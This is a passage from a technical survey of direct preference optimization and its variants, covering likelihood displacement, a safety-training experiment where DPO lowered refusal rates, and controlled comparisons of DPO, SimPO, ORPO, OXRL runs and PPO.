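$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can set each vector freely, which is not true of a neural network, so the team tested the prediction. They scored the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 at five levels of similarity, and trained on each group separately. The order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement. An earlier paper had suggested measuring similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but this did not predict displacement.

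The most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more often. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between the two when both or neither were refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals.

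| Share of unsafe training prompts refused | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training data. The training data encouraged only refusing, so the models were not trading safety for helpfulness. Pairs of two refusals caused the drop on their own, much as the pair of "No" and "Never" did, and so did pairs of two harmful answers.

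Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, as CPO and several other variants do, prevented the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, and scoring the pairs takes one forward pass over the dataset. DPO on a separate set of refusals and harmful answers, written by many models and labeled by people, caused no displacement either. IPO still caused displacement in the single-word experiments.

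A safety team could easily make this mistake, because asking a fairly safe model for two answers and ranking them is a cheap and common way to get preference data. The loss would still fall, so the team has to measure refusals directly to detect the problem. However, the test was deliberately narrow and used small models, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has worked well.

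### New answers during training

A fixed dataset leaves a wider gap, because offline losses barely constrain the probabilities of answers outside it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset compares only two. IPO sets the ratio between those two, say 3 to 1. Probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% then minimize the loss, but so do 3%, 1% and 96%. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model can minimize IPO's loss perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly on the original RLHF objective when the data cover too few answers.

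Some methods address this by generating better data before training. Google's RSO samples answers from the SFT model and randomly discards some, low-scoring ones most often, so that the rest resemble samples from the optimal policy. Meng and colleagues used a simpler procedure for some of their experiments. The starting model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a small ranking model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. These answers are on-policy when training begins but become less so as the model changes.

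Iterative DPO repeats this procedure. After one round of training, the new model generates answers, a reward model or language-model judge ranks them, and another round of DPO follows. Some versions also replace the reference model with the latest model. Online DPO shortens the cycle to one or a few training steps. Both methods again require compute to generate and judge text.

For chat answers, a few rounds add a modest amount of compute. If the answers are a tenth as long as those in Li and colleagues' PPO runs, three rounds of five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt would take around 40 GPU-hours at the same generation speed. That is similar to the whole DPO run for Zephyr, but it doesn't include judging the answers. A student with four A100s could manage that, though building and debugging the loop takes more work than downloading a dataset.

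Later rounds may also make displacement more likely, because a model's answers to a prompt can become more alike as it improves. Razin and colleagues note that iterative training often starts from an already partly aligned model, as their safety experiment did.

### Variants in 2026

Some losses published in 2026 repair earlier variants. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of tuning SimPO, whose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ interact. Good values depend on how far apart the two answers in a typical pair are. When the gap was small, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3% to 49%. With a larger $\beta$ and a wider gap, the same change made almost no difference.

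ξ-DPO replaces both settings with a single target, $\xi$, for the relative gap

$$g = \frac{a_c-a_r}{|a_c+a_r|}.$$

This ratio lies between −1 and 1, and any common scaling factor such as $\beta$ cancels. For the wine pair at the start of training it is 0.9 / 5.1, or 0.18. The loss squares the distance to the target, as IPO does, but gives almost no weight to pairs already past it, so it doesn't pull well-separated answers back together. To choose $\xi$, Fan and colleagues measure $g$ on the whole dataset with the starting model and take a high percentile, the 95th or the 99.9th depending on how the pairs were made. For one Llama dataset this gave 0.35. In their training curves, the chosen answers became more probable, whereas under AlphaDPO, a relative of SimPO, both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable.

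A reliable rule of this kind could save more computing power than removing the reference model did. Trying three values of $\beta$ with each of three values of $\gamma$ takes nine training runs, and SimPO's 20% saving applies to each run.

*Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each preference pair by the quality of the data and by how well the model is currently doing. DPO's gradient weight already reflects the model's progress, so weighting by quality is the more distinctive addition.

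### Papers that explain DPO

CPO, ORPO, SimPO and offset DPO are mainly alternative losses. Razin and colleagues instead explained a failure that several losses share, which let them fix it by changing the data. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and *The Importance of Online Data* likewise show what a low loss does not guarantee.

Other theoretical papers show how closely the variants are related. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* describes eight methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and offset DPO, in one table by their base policy, loss function and any extra constraint. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) derives many variants from a framework based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and leaves experiments to future work.

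Many papers both analyze existing methods and propose a new loss. IPO came out of a general analysis of RLHF and DPO. Zhao and colleagues studied which components of the variants were useful, then combined three of them into a new loss, RainbowPO. They also found that SimPO's $\gamma$ is equivalent to an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen answer the same per-token advantage, so SimPO does not entirely eliminate the reference model it was meant to remove. Finally, they showed that the preference term in ORPO is approximately a length-normalized DPO loss without a reference model, a connection to SimPO that earlier work had missed.

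Theoretical work on the original method has continued too. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) appeared in October 2026.

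## Controlled tests of the variants against plain DPO

New DPO variants usually beat DPO in the papers that introduce them. When researchers train several methods under the same conditions, most of these gains shrink or disappear, and the ranking of the methods changes with the model, the task and the settings. The controlled tests also have problems. The one covering the most variants could not reliably have detected a gain of four percentage points.

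### How variant papers measure improvement

A typical variant paper starts from an open model with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trains it on UltraFeedback, or on new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. A language model then judges the result on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of AlpacaEval, uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the answers that the model has to beat and to judge the comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite 68.5% agreement between this judge and people, which is not far below the rate of about 73% at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other.

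A bigger problem is that judges tend to favor long answers. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and then with DPO, which doubled the average length of its answers from 892 to 1,778 characters. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose 15.3 points, from 6.9% to 22.2%. Its length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate that removes the effect of length, rose only 6.2 points, from 18.6% to 24.8%.

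Length control also changes how the variants compare with DPO. The table shows results from Zhao and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after they tuned both methods. They used a second judge, Llama 3 70B, to check the first.

| Judge and measure | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 43.7% | 48.4% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 43.9% | 44.6% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 60.1% | 60.9% | 0.8 |
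| Llama 3 70B, raw | 58.2% | 56.5% | −1.7 |
| Average answer length, characters | 2,284 | 1,843 | |

Every row compares the same two models. Depending on the row, SimPO is clearly better than DPO, about as good, or slightly worse.

### Unequal tuning

A variant can also look good because its authors put more effort into it than into the DPO baseline. Zhao and colleagues first compared the methods after one pass through the training data. SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.0%, and DPO reached 38.0%. With three passes and further tuning, DPO rose to 43.7% while SimPO barely changed, so SimPO's lead fell from 10 points to less than 5 with no change to DPO's loss. IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO all did worse than DPO in the one-pass comparison. ORPO scored 22.9%, the same as the model it started from.

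The choice of $\beta$ matters too. Pan and colleagues tried seven values for DPO on each of four models. The best value was 0.005 for two of the models, 0.01 for another and 0.05 for the last, all below the usual default of 0.1. Someone who tunes a new method carefully but leaves DPO at 0.1 may therefore find an improvement that has little to do with the new loss.

Pan and colleagues tuned both methods and found that SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points of length-controlled win rate on two base models that they had taken through SFT themselves. On two instruct models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, DPO was ahead by 2.5 and 0.5 points. The researchers suspect that SimPO's length correction helped less on the instruct models because the answers in their training pairs were closer in length. They trained the base models on the original UltraFeedback pairs,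 in which the shorter answer is on average 47% shorter than the longer one. For the instruct models they generated new pairs, in which the average difference was only 22% to 30%.

A fair hyperparameter search takes many runs. One such search took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO on each of four models, or 140 in total. A student with enough computing time for ten or twenty DPO runs could use all of it tuning one baseline on one model. Small budgets therefore probably encourage weak baselines, even though DPO takes little compute to run.

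### The OXRL study

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author study, tried to remove such differences by putting 51 training methods into one program called OXRL. Its offline preference methods share the same data handling and optimizer and differ only in the loss. The study's roughly 240 runs used about 235 GPU-hours on H100s, including evaluation, and Li puts the total cost at roughly $705. On four A100s, the study would have taken about five or six days, which a fairly typical academic could have managed in 2024.

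Li started from the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems, while SFT used the correct solutions supplied with the dataset. A program checked the final answers to 1,319 test problems, so no judge could favor long answers. The table gives the percentage correct. All 7B runs used LoRA, and the GRPO row is the best of three versions.

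| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO did worst of these methods at the three smaller model sizes and best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size rather than LoRA, because 3B runs with and without LoRA gave similar results.

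Formatting explains part of the reversal. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the required format. This helps explain the oddly low 3B row, since the 3B starting model gets 62.9% under a more flexible search for the answer. By that flexible measure, DPO is the best of the five trained 7B models at 85.0%, while SimPO gets 81.0%. SimPO's lead at 7B under strict scoring therefore comes from putting more answers in the required format.

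The differences on GSM8K did not carry over to other tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five of the 1.5B models that Li trained on GSM8K scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models' averages were all within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

### Twenty losses with five runs each

For the central experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. These 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours in total, slightly less than the low estimate for training Zephyr once. None of the variants did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. The table shows some of the results.

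| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

ORPO's 4.1 points would count as significant at the usual 5% threshold. But with 19 comparisons, one is likely to pass that threshold by luck, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026.

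With only five runs per method, the corrected threshold is very hard to reach. If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}.$$

At this sample size, a p-value below 0.0026 requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or $4.3 \times 1.44 \approx 6.2$ points. ORPO's scores varied less, which lowers the standard error to 1.05. But Li used Welch's t-test, which is stricter when the two groups differ this much in variance and would require about six standard errors, again roughly 6 points.

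Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point or more, but by the arithmetic above, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for that chance of detection. The experiment therefore makes a very large advantage over DPO unlikely for any of these variants at these settings, but several of them could be 2 to 4 points better. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points, though the best of 19 results is usually partly due to luck.

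Li also concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, which is hard to reconcile with scores that range from 38% to 54%. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the remaining 18 averages still span 8 points, whereas chance alone would typically produce a span of about 4. The figure for size mostly reflects how good the larger models already were before this training, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

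The two highest-scoring variants, ORPO and DPOP, both keep the chosen answer likely. ORPO includes an SFT term, and DPOP penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. Plain SFT on the supplied solutions scored 54.4%, higher than all 20 methods. On this task, the variants may have gained mainly by behaving more like SFT.

#### A bug in the random seeds

Li found late in the project that the program had not passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so many runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing this, Li retrained the five main offline methods at 1.5B parameters with three seeds each, and their ranking stayed the same.

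The fix does not explain two results of the 100-run experiment. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet every method's test scores varied. Li generated the answers without random sampling, so identical models should have had identical scores. DPO's standard deviation was also larger in this experiment (2.27 points) than in the corrected runs (0.61). If 0.61 were the right figure for both, ORPO's lead would easily be statistically significant.

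#### SimPO's settings

SimPO's bad result at 1.5B probably comes from a poor choice of $\beta$. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Li describes the settings in this experiment as each method's published defaults, but 0.1 is a default for DPO. Pan and colleagues, who followed the SimPO paper, tried only $\beta = 2.0$ and $\beta = 2.5$. Their best runs all used 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 1.0 and 1.4.

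SimPO's target is a gap of $\gamma/\beta$ between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. With Pan and colleagues' settings, the target is about 0.5, so a typical token of the chosen answer should be about 1.6 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the target is 5, or about 150 times as probable, which almost no pair will reach.

In the wine example, where the gap at the start is 0.9, SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.2$ gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.26, compared with 0.77 for a pair with no gap. With the OXRL settings, the two weights are 0.60 and 0.62, so training continues almost as strongly on pairs that the model already separates well, and SimPO has no reference model to limit this. The one significant result among the 19 comparisons is therefore weak evidence about SimPO as it was meant to be used.

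SimPO got the top score at 7B with the same settings, so they don't always do harm. But its 2-point lead over DPO could be chance, because the bug made repeated runs at that size identical and a score on 1,319 problems has a sampling error of about 1 point.

#### The online runs

GRPO, the only online method in the main table, beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B. SFT also beat DPO at that size, and GRPO led the best offline method by 3.6 points. A GRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours, about eight times the 0.33 for a DPO run. At 0.5B, GRPO used almost 90 times as much GPU time as DPO and scored slightly lower. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes.

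The other two versions of GRPO did badly, scoring 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B parameters, although these figures come from only one pass through the training data. Online training did not help unless the details were right.

Compute limited what Li could test online. Nine online runs at 0.5B took 54 GPU-hours, more than all 100 offline runs of DPO and its variants (20 losses, five runs each). The comparison with online training stops at 1.5B, and Li says there are no online results at 3B or 7B because each online run needed two GPUs.

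### Other comparisons on mathematics

Two earlier studies also compared DPO variants on GSM8K. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, starting separately from an SFT model, the pretrained model without SFT, and an instruct model. They used the same learning rate and $\beta = 0.1$ for all four methods, but $\beta$ plays a different role in each loss, so a shared value can favor some methods over others. Each run took five to eight hours on six A100s, and they did not repeat runs with different seeds.

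Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (*PORT*, 2024) built preference pairs from the worked solutions in GSM8K. The chosen answer was the next step of a correct solution, and the rejected answer was the same step with random digits, so that "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19". They trained Falcon2-11B with LoRA. DPO outperformed IPO, KTO and ORPO, "even with extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately".

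The tuning still favored DPO, because Lahlou and colleagues searched over its learning rate, number of passes and $\beta$, but tuned only $\beta$ for IPO and KTO and reused DPO's other two settings. ORPO did best at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, so low that the model can hardly have changed, and it scored 55.42%, almost the same as the SFT model's 55.43%. Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, the same problems they used for the final scores.

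The table puts these GSM8K results next to those from OXRL. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Starting point | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruct | 49.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 51.4 | **53.9** | 38.2 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | – | – | **85.8** |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2-11B, after SFT | **58.9** | 56.4 | 54.6 | – | 55.4 | – |
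| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, after SFT | 30.6 | 31.3 | **34.7** | 27.9 | – | – |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, no SFT | 36.0 | 19.9 | **42.2** | 34.2 | – | – |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instruct | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | **38.5** | – | – |

Across the six rows, five different methods come first. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO is the best method overall, and it does well in all three of their rows, but it comes last in two of the other three. Oddly, Lahlou and colleagues cite the Mistral study as confirming that DPO still outperforms its variants.

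### Comparisons on broader tests

For their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment with DPO and eight related methods. They followed the SimPO paper's setup, using base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but tested the models on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

On the Mistral base model, ORPO had the highest average, 31.6 against 26.8 for DPO. A single benchmark of instruction following, IFEval, accounts for about 60% of that lead. On the Llama base model the best method was SLiC-HF, which is older than DPO. It averaged 35.1, ORPO 34.5 and DPO 33.9. (Liu and colleagues write that ORPO was best on both base models, but their own table contradicts this.)

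On the Mistral instruct model, ORPO had the lowest average of the nine methods, and on the Llama instruct model it tied for lowest. Preference training hardly helped either model on the six benchmarks. Mistral's average fell from 34.9 to 34.2 or lower, and the best method raised Llama's only from 38.6 to 38.7. The same kind of training can add many points to a chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so much of what it improves there must be something these six benchmarks don't measure, such as style or helpfulness.

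*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Korean university KAIST, is a much larger comparison that varied the tasks, rewards and settings as well as the algorithm. Li reports 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs. That is about 200 runs per algorithm, which leaves far more room for tuning than five runs at one setting. All the runs used one model size, so they could not show whether the order of the methods changes with scale, as SimPO's position did in OXRL. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* (2024) tested 16 algorithms, also with extensive searches over their settings.

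### A variant that beat tuned DPO

RainbowPO, which combines parts of earlier variants, is the best evidence that changing the loss can help. Zhao and colleagues, at Columbia University and the bank Capital One, tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RainbowPO had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, against 43.7% for tuned DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain the 8-point gap.

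The gap is smaller in raw win rate, at 4.0 points. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it is 3.8 points with length control and 1.5 without. RainbowPO still beat DPO on all four measures, but SimPO did not. RainbowPO's answers were also shorter than DPO's, so a judge's bias toward longer answers can't have caused the lead.

Zhao and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a DPO model that scored 41.9%. Length normalization raised the score to 44.3%, and a reference model that blends the SFT model with SimPO's margin raised it to 47.5%. Adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which does not change the loss, added another point. The last 3 points came from scaling each pair's margin by how predictable the two answers were under the starting model.

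Tuned DPO scored 43.7%, higher than the 41.9% above. Length normalization scored only 0.6 points more than tuned DPO, although it might have gained more with equally thorough tuning. The Allen Institute for AI later chose length-normalized DPO for its open model Tülu 3. Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose their settings, including those for DPO, but RainbowPO has more settings to adjust and so more ways to fit the benchmark. They tested only one starting model and cite limited computing resources as a reason.

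Several well-known changes failed in the same experiments. IPO's squared loss lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, and SimPO's margin gave no benefit when added to ordinary DPO. An SFT term lowered length-normalized DPO's score by 4.4 points, although the two leading variants in OXRL keep the chosen answer likely. Imitating the chosen answer more closely is useful in GSM8K, where it is a correct solution, but in chat data it is only the better of the available answers, and a good model may be able to write a better one.

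### Changing the data instead

Li advises researchers to invest in better data rather than new losses. The advice may be right, but the OXRL experiments could not test it because they gave every preference method the same kind of training pairs.

*PORT* compares the effect of changing the loss with that of changing the rejected answers. When Lahlou and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the loss, GSM8K scores ranged from 54.6% to 58.9%. They also kept DPO fixed and changed how they made the rejected answers. Random digits gave 58.9%, or 59.3% with three rejected answers for each correct step. Wrong steps written by a small Gemma model gave 53.7%, and using three of those lowered the score to 51.4%, compared with 54.7% for the base model. Changing the rejected answers moved the score by almost 8 points and changing the loss by about 4, though both figures come from single runs.

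*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters less. The *PORT* results don't contradict this, because all its chosen answers were correct solutions and only the rejected ones could vary.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from IBM and the Technical University of Munich, compared five open DPO datasets. The team labeled the pairs automatically to find noisy and redundant ones, then selected the best pairs from all five to make a new dataset, UltraMix. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five, but models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. If the answers are of similar length, each pass through UltraMix also takes about 30% less computing time, a larger saving than SimPO's 20%.

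## Controlled tests of DPO against online reinforcement learning

Researchers who trained the same models with both methods in 2024 mostly found PPO ahead of offline DPO, by about a point on broad benchmarks and by much more on competitive programming. In 2025, researchers ran experiments that traced most of the gap to DPO's fixed dataset. DPO does about as well as online reinforcement learning when it trains on new answers from the current model.

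In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), mostly at Tsinghua University, asked why DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks when OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with a reward model and PPO. Either the companies were using the worse method or academics had been running PPO badly. The team concluded that the second explanation was closer to the truth.

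### Answers outside the dataset

The main argument for online training concerns coverage. DPO shares IPO's weakness with answers that no preference pair contains. Suppose the reference model gives the blotting advice and the remark about grapes 50% each, and never recommends bleach. The dataset contains one pair, which prefers the blotting advice. If the trained model gives the advice probability $a$ and the remark probability $b$, the DPO loss is

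$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. A model that recommends blotting 10% of the time and bleach 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always recommends blotting. PPO cannot end up there, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the other way round.

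The proof applies only when the reference probability is exactly zero, but a real language model gives every answer some probability, however small. By DPO's own derivation, any policy that minimizes its loss is then also the best policy for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so in theory the two methods have the same solutions.

DPO and PPO differ during training because only PPO generates and scores answers from outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this difference on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. The reward model overrated some answers outside the dataset, much as DPO did, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 11% to 23%.

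The benefit of training on fresh samples depends on how often the starting model already writes good answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), a team that included four of DPO's six original authors, tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They based the reward on answer length so that they knew the true reward. When the reward favored very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster from fresh samples than from stale ones. When it favored the length the model usually wrote, freshness made little difference. In the short-answer tasks, DPO with on-policy data beat both offline DPO and PPO, though the team warns against assuming that it always would.

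New answers help even though no person judges them. The reward model that scores them learned from the same preference pairs that offline DPO uses, but it can apply what it learned to the answers the policy generates now, including mistakes that appear nowhere in the dataset. This only works if its scores are accurate on those answers.

### Dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and on programming with Code Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters. The table shows their results for SFT, DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. The programming problems come from APPS and CodeContests. A model solves an APPS problem if at least one of five programs passes the tests, and a CodeContests problem if at least one of ten programs chosen from 1,000 samples passes.

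| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score, 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers, 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety data, 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, 34B | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

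The dialogue results favor PPO only modestly. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, and called the rest ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO, 45 to 29.

On the safety data, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised this to 95.8%. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

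The code results are less decisive than they look, because a score of zero from a model that started at 15.2% means that training broke it. Xu and colleagues report that the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. DPO had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have been very unlike what Code Llama would write. DPO's results also depended heavily on the starting model. On APPS at 13B, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when it started from an SFT model and 0.24% from the pretrained model, while PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%.

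The team also tuned PPO more than DPO. Their first version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems at 34B, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalizing the advantages, using a much larger batch and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised this to 44.4%. A group that stopped at the first version would have reported that PPO was a poor method for code. For DPO, the team varied the batch size and $\beta$ but reports only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$. This is twice Zephyr's, and a lower rate might have prevented the collapse.

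### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more even comparison at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. After searching over the main settings of both methods, they trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B with DPO and PPO on five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

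| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that gain came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Without that dataset, PPO scored very slightly lower than DPO on safety. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through a math problem in steps without being shown how, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

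Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. This 9.5-point range is not quite comparable to PPO's average lead of 0.7 points, because a range across 14 options tends to be larger than an average difference between two. But moving from Nectar to UltraFeedback, the best two datasets, raised the score by 2.6 points in the table above, more than PPO's lead on any of the five datasets. A student who had already downloaded UltraFeedback had most of the available improvement and gave up about 1.2 points by not running PPO.

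Even that number is uncertain, because the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a later test of training speed. Repeated runs therefore seem to vary by about half a point. In the speed test, PPO also needed a long run to keep its advantage over DPO. Generation took over 95% of PPO's training time. Generating answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut the run from 60 hours to 12, but the model then trained on some slightly outdated answers, and its score fell to 61.1, about the same as DPO's.

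PPO can also train on unlabeled prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up when both methods use the same data. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, Ivison and colleagues raised the 13B model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Results were similar on Llama 3 8B, where DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model scored 65.8. The paper's text says that DPO did better on Llama 3, but its table mostly shows the reverse. One PPO run on Llama 3, with extra math and code prompts, dropped to 58.9.

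### The experiments behind Tülu 3

Some months later, the Allen Institute had to choose a method for its next open model. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes two rounds of tests. In the first, the team trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with each of four methods.

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
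| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the checkpoint, so the team adopted it. The team also ran it the most times. Its best run made one pass through the data, while an otherwise identical run with three passes scored 53.4, almost 4 points lower. The team ran plain DPO only once, with three passes, so the table cannot show that length normalization is why the best run beat plain DPO.

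The second round compared DPO with PPO on a later preference mix, using the same prompts for both. The team trained the reward model once without tuning it, then tried PPO with several KL penalties and warm-up schedules. PPO's results stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two servers, while DPO took 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per server, that is 448 GPU-hours for PPO and 32 for DPO.

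This result seems to contradict Ivison and colleagues, several of whom worked in the same group. One likely reason is the untuned reward model, and the team says more tuning or compute could well have improved PPO. Another may be that some pairs in Tülu 3's mix contained an answer from the model's own SFT version, so the dataset already covered some of what PPO would have explored. The team found that including such answers improved DPO.

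The team kept PPO for a separate stage after DPO, using RLVR to train the model on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following, where a program could check the answers. At 8B, this raised GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The RLVR run took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the final DPO run, although the team used a checkpoint from before the end of the RLVR run.

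### DPO with fresh answers

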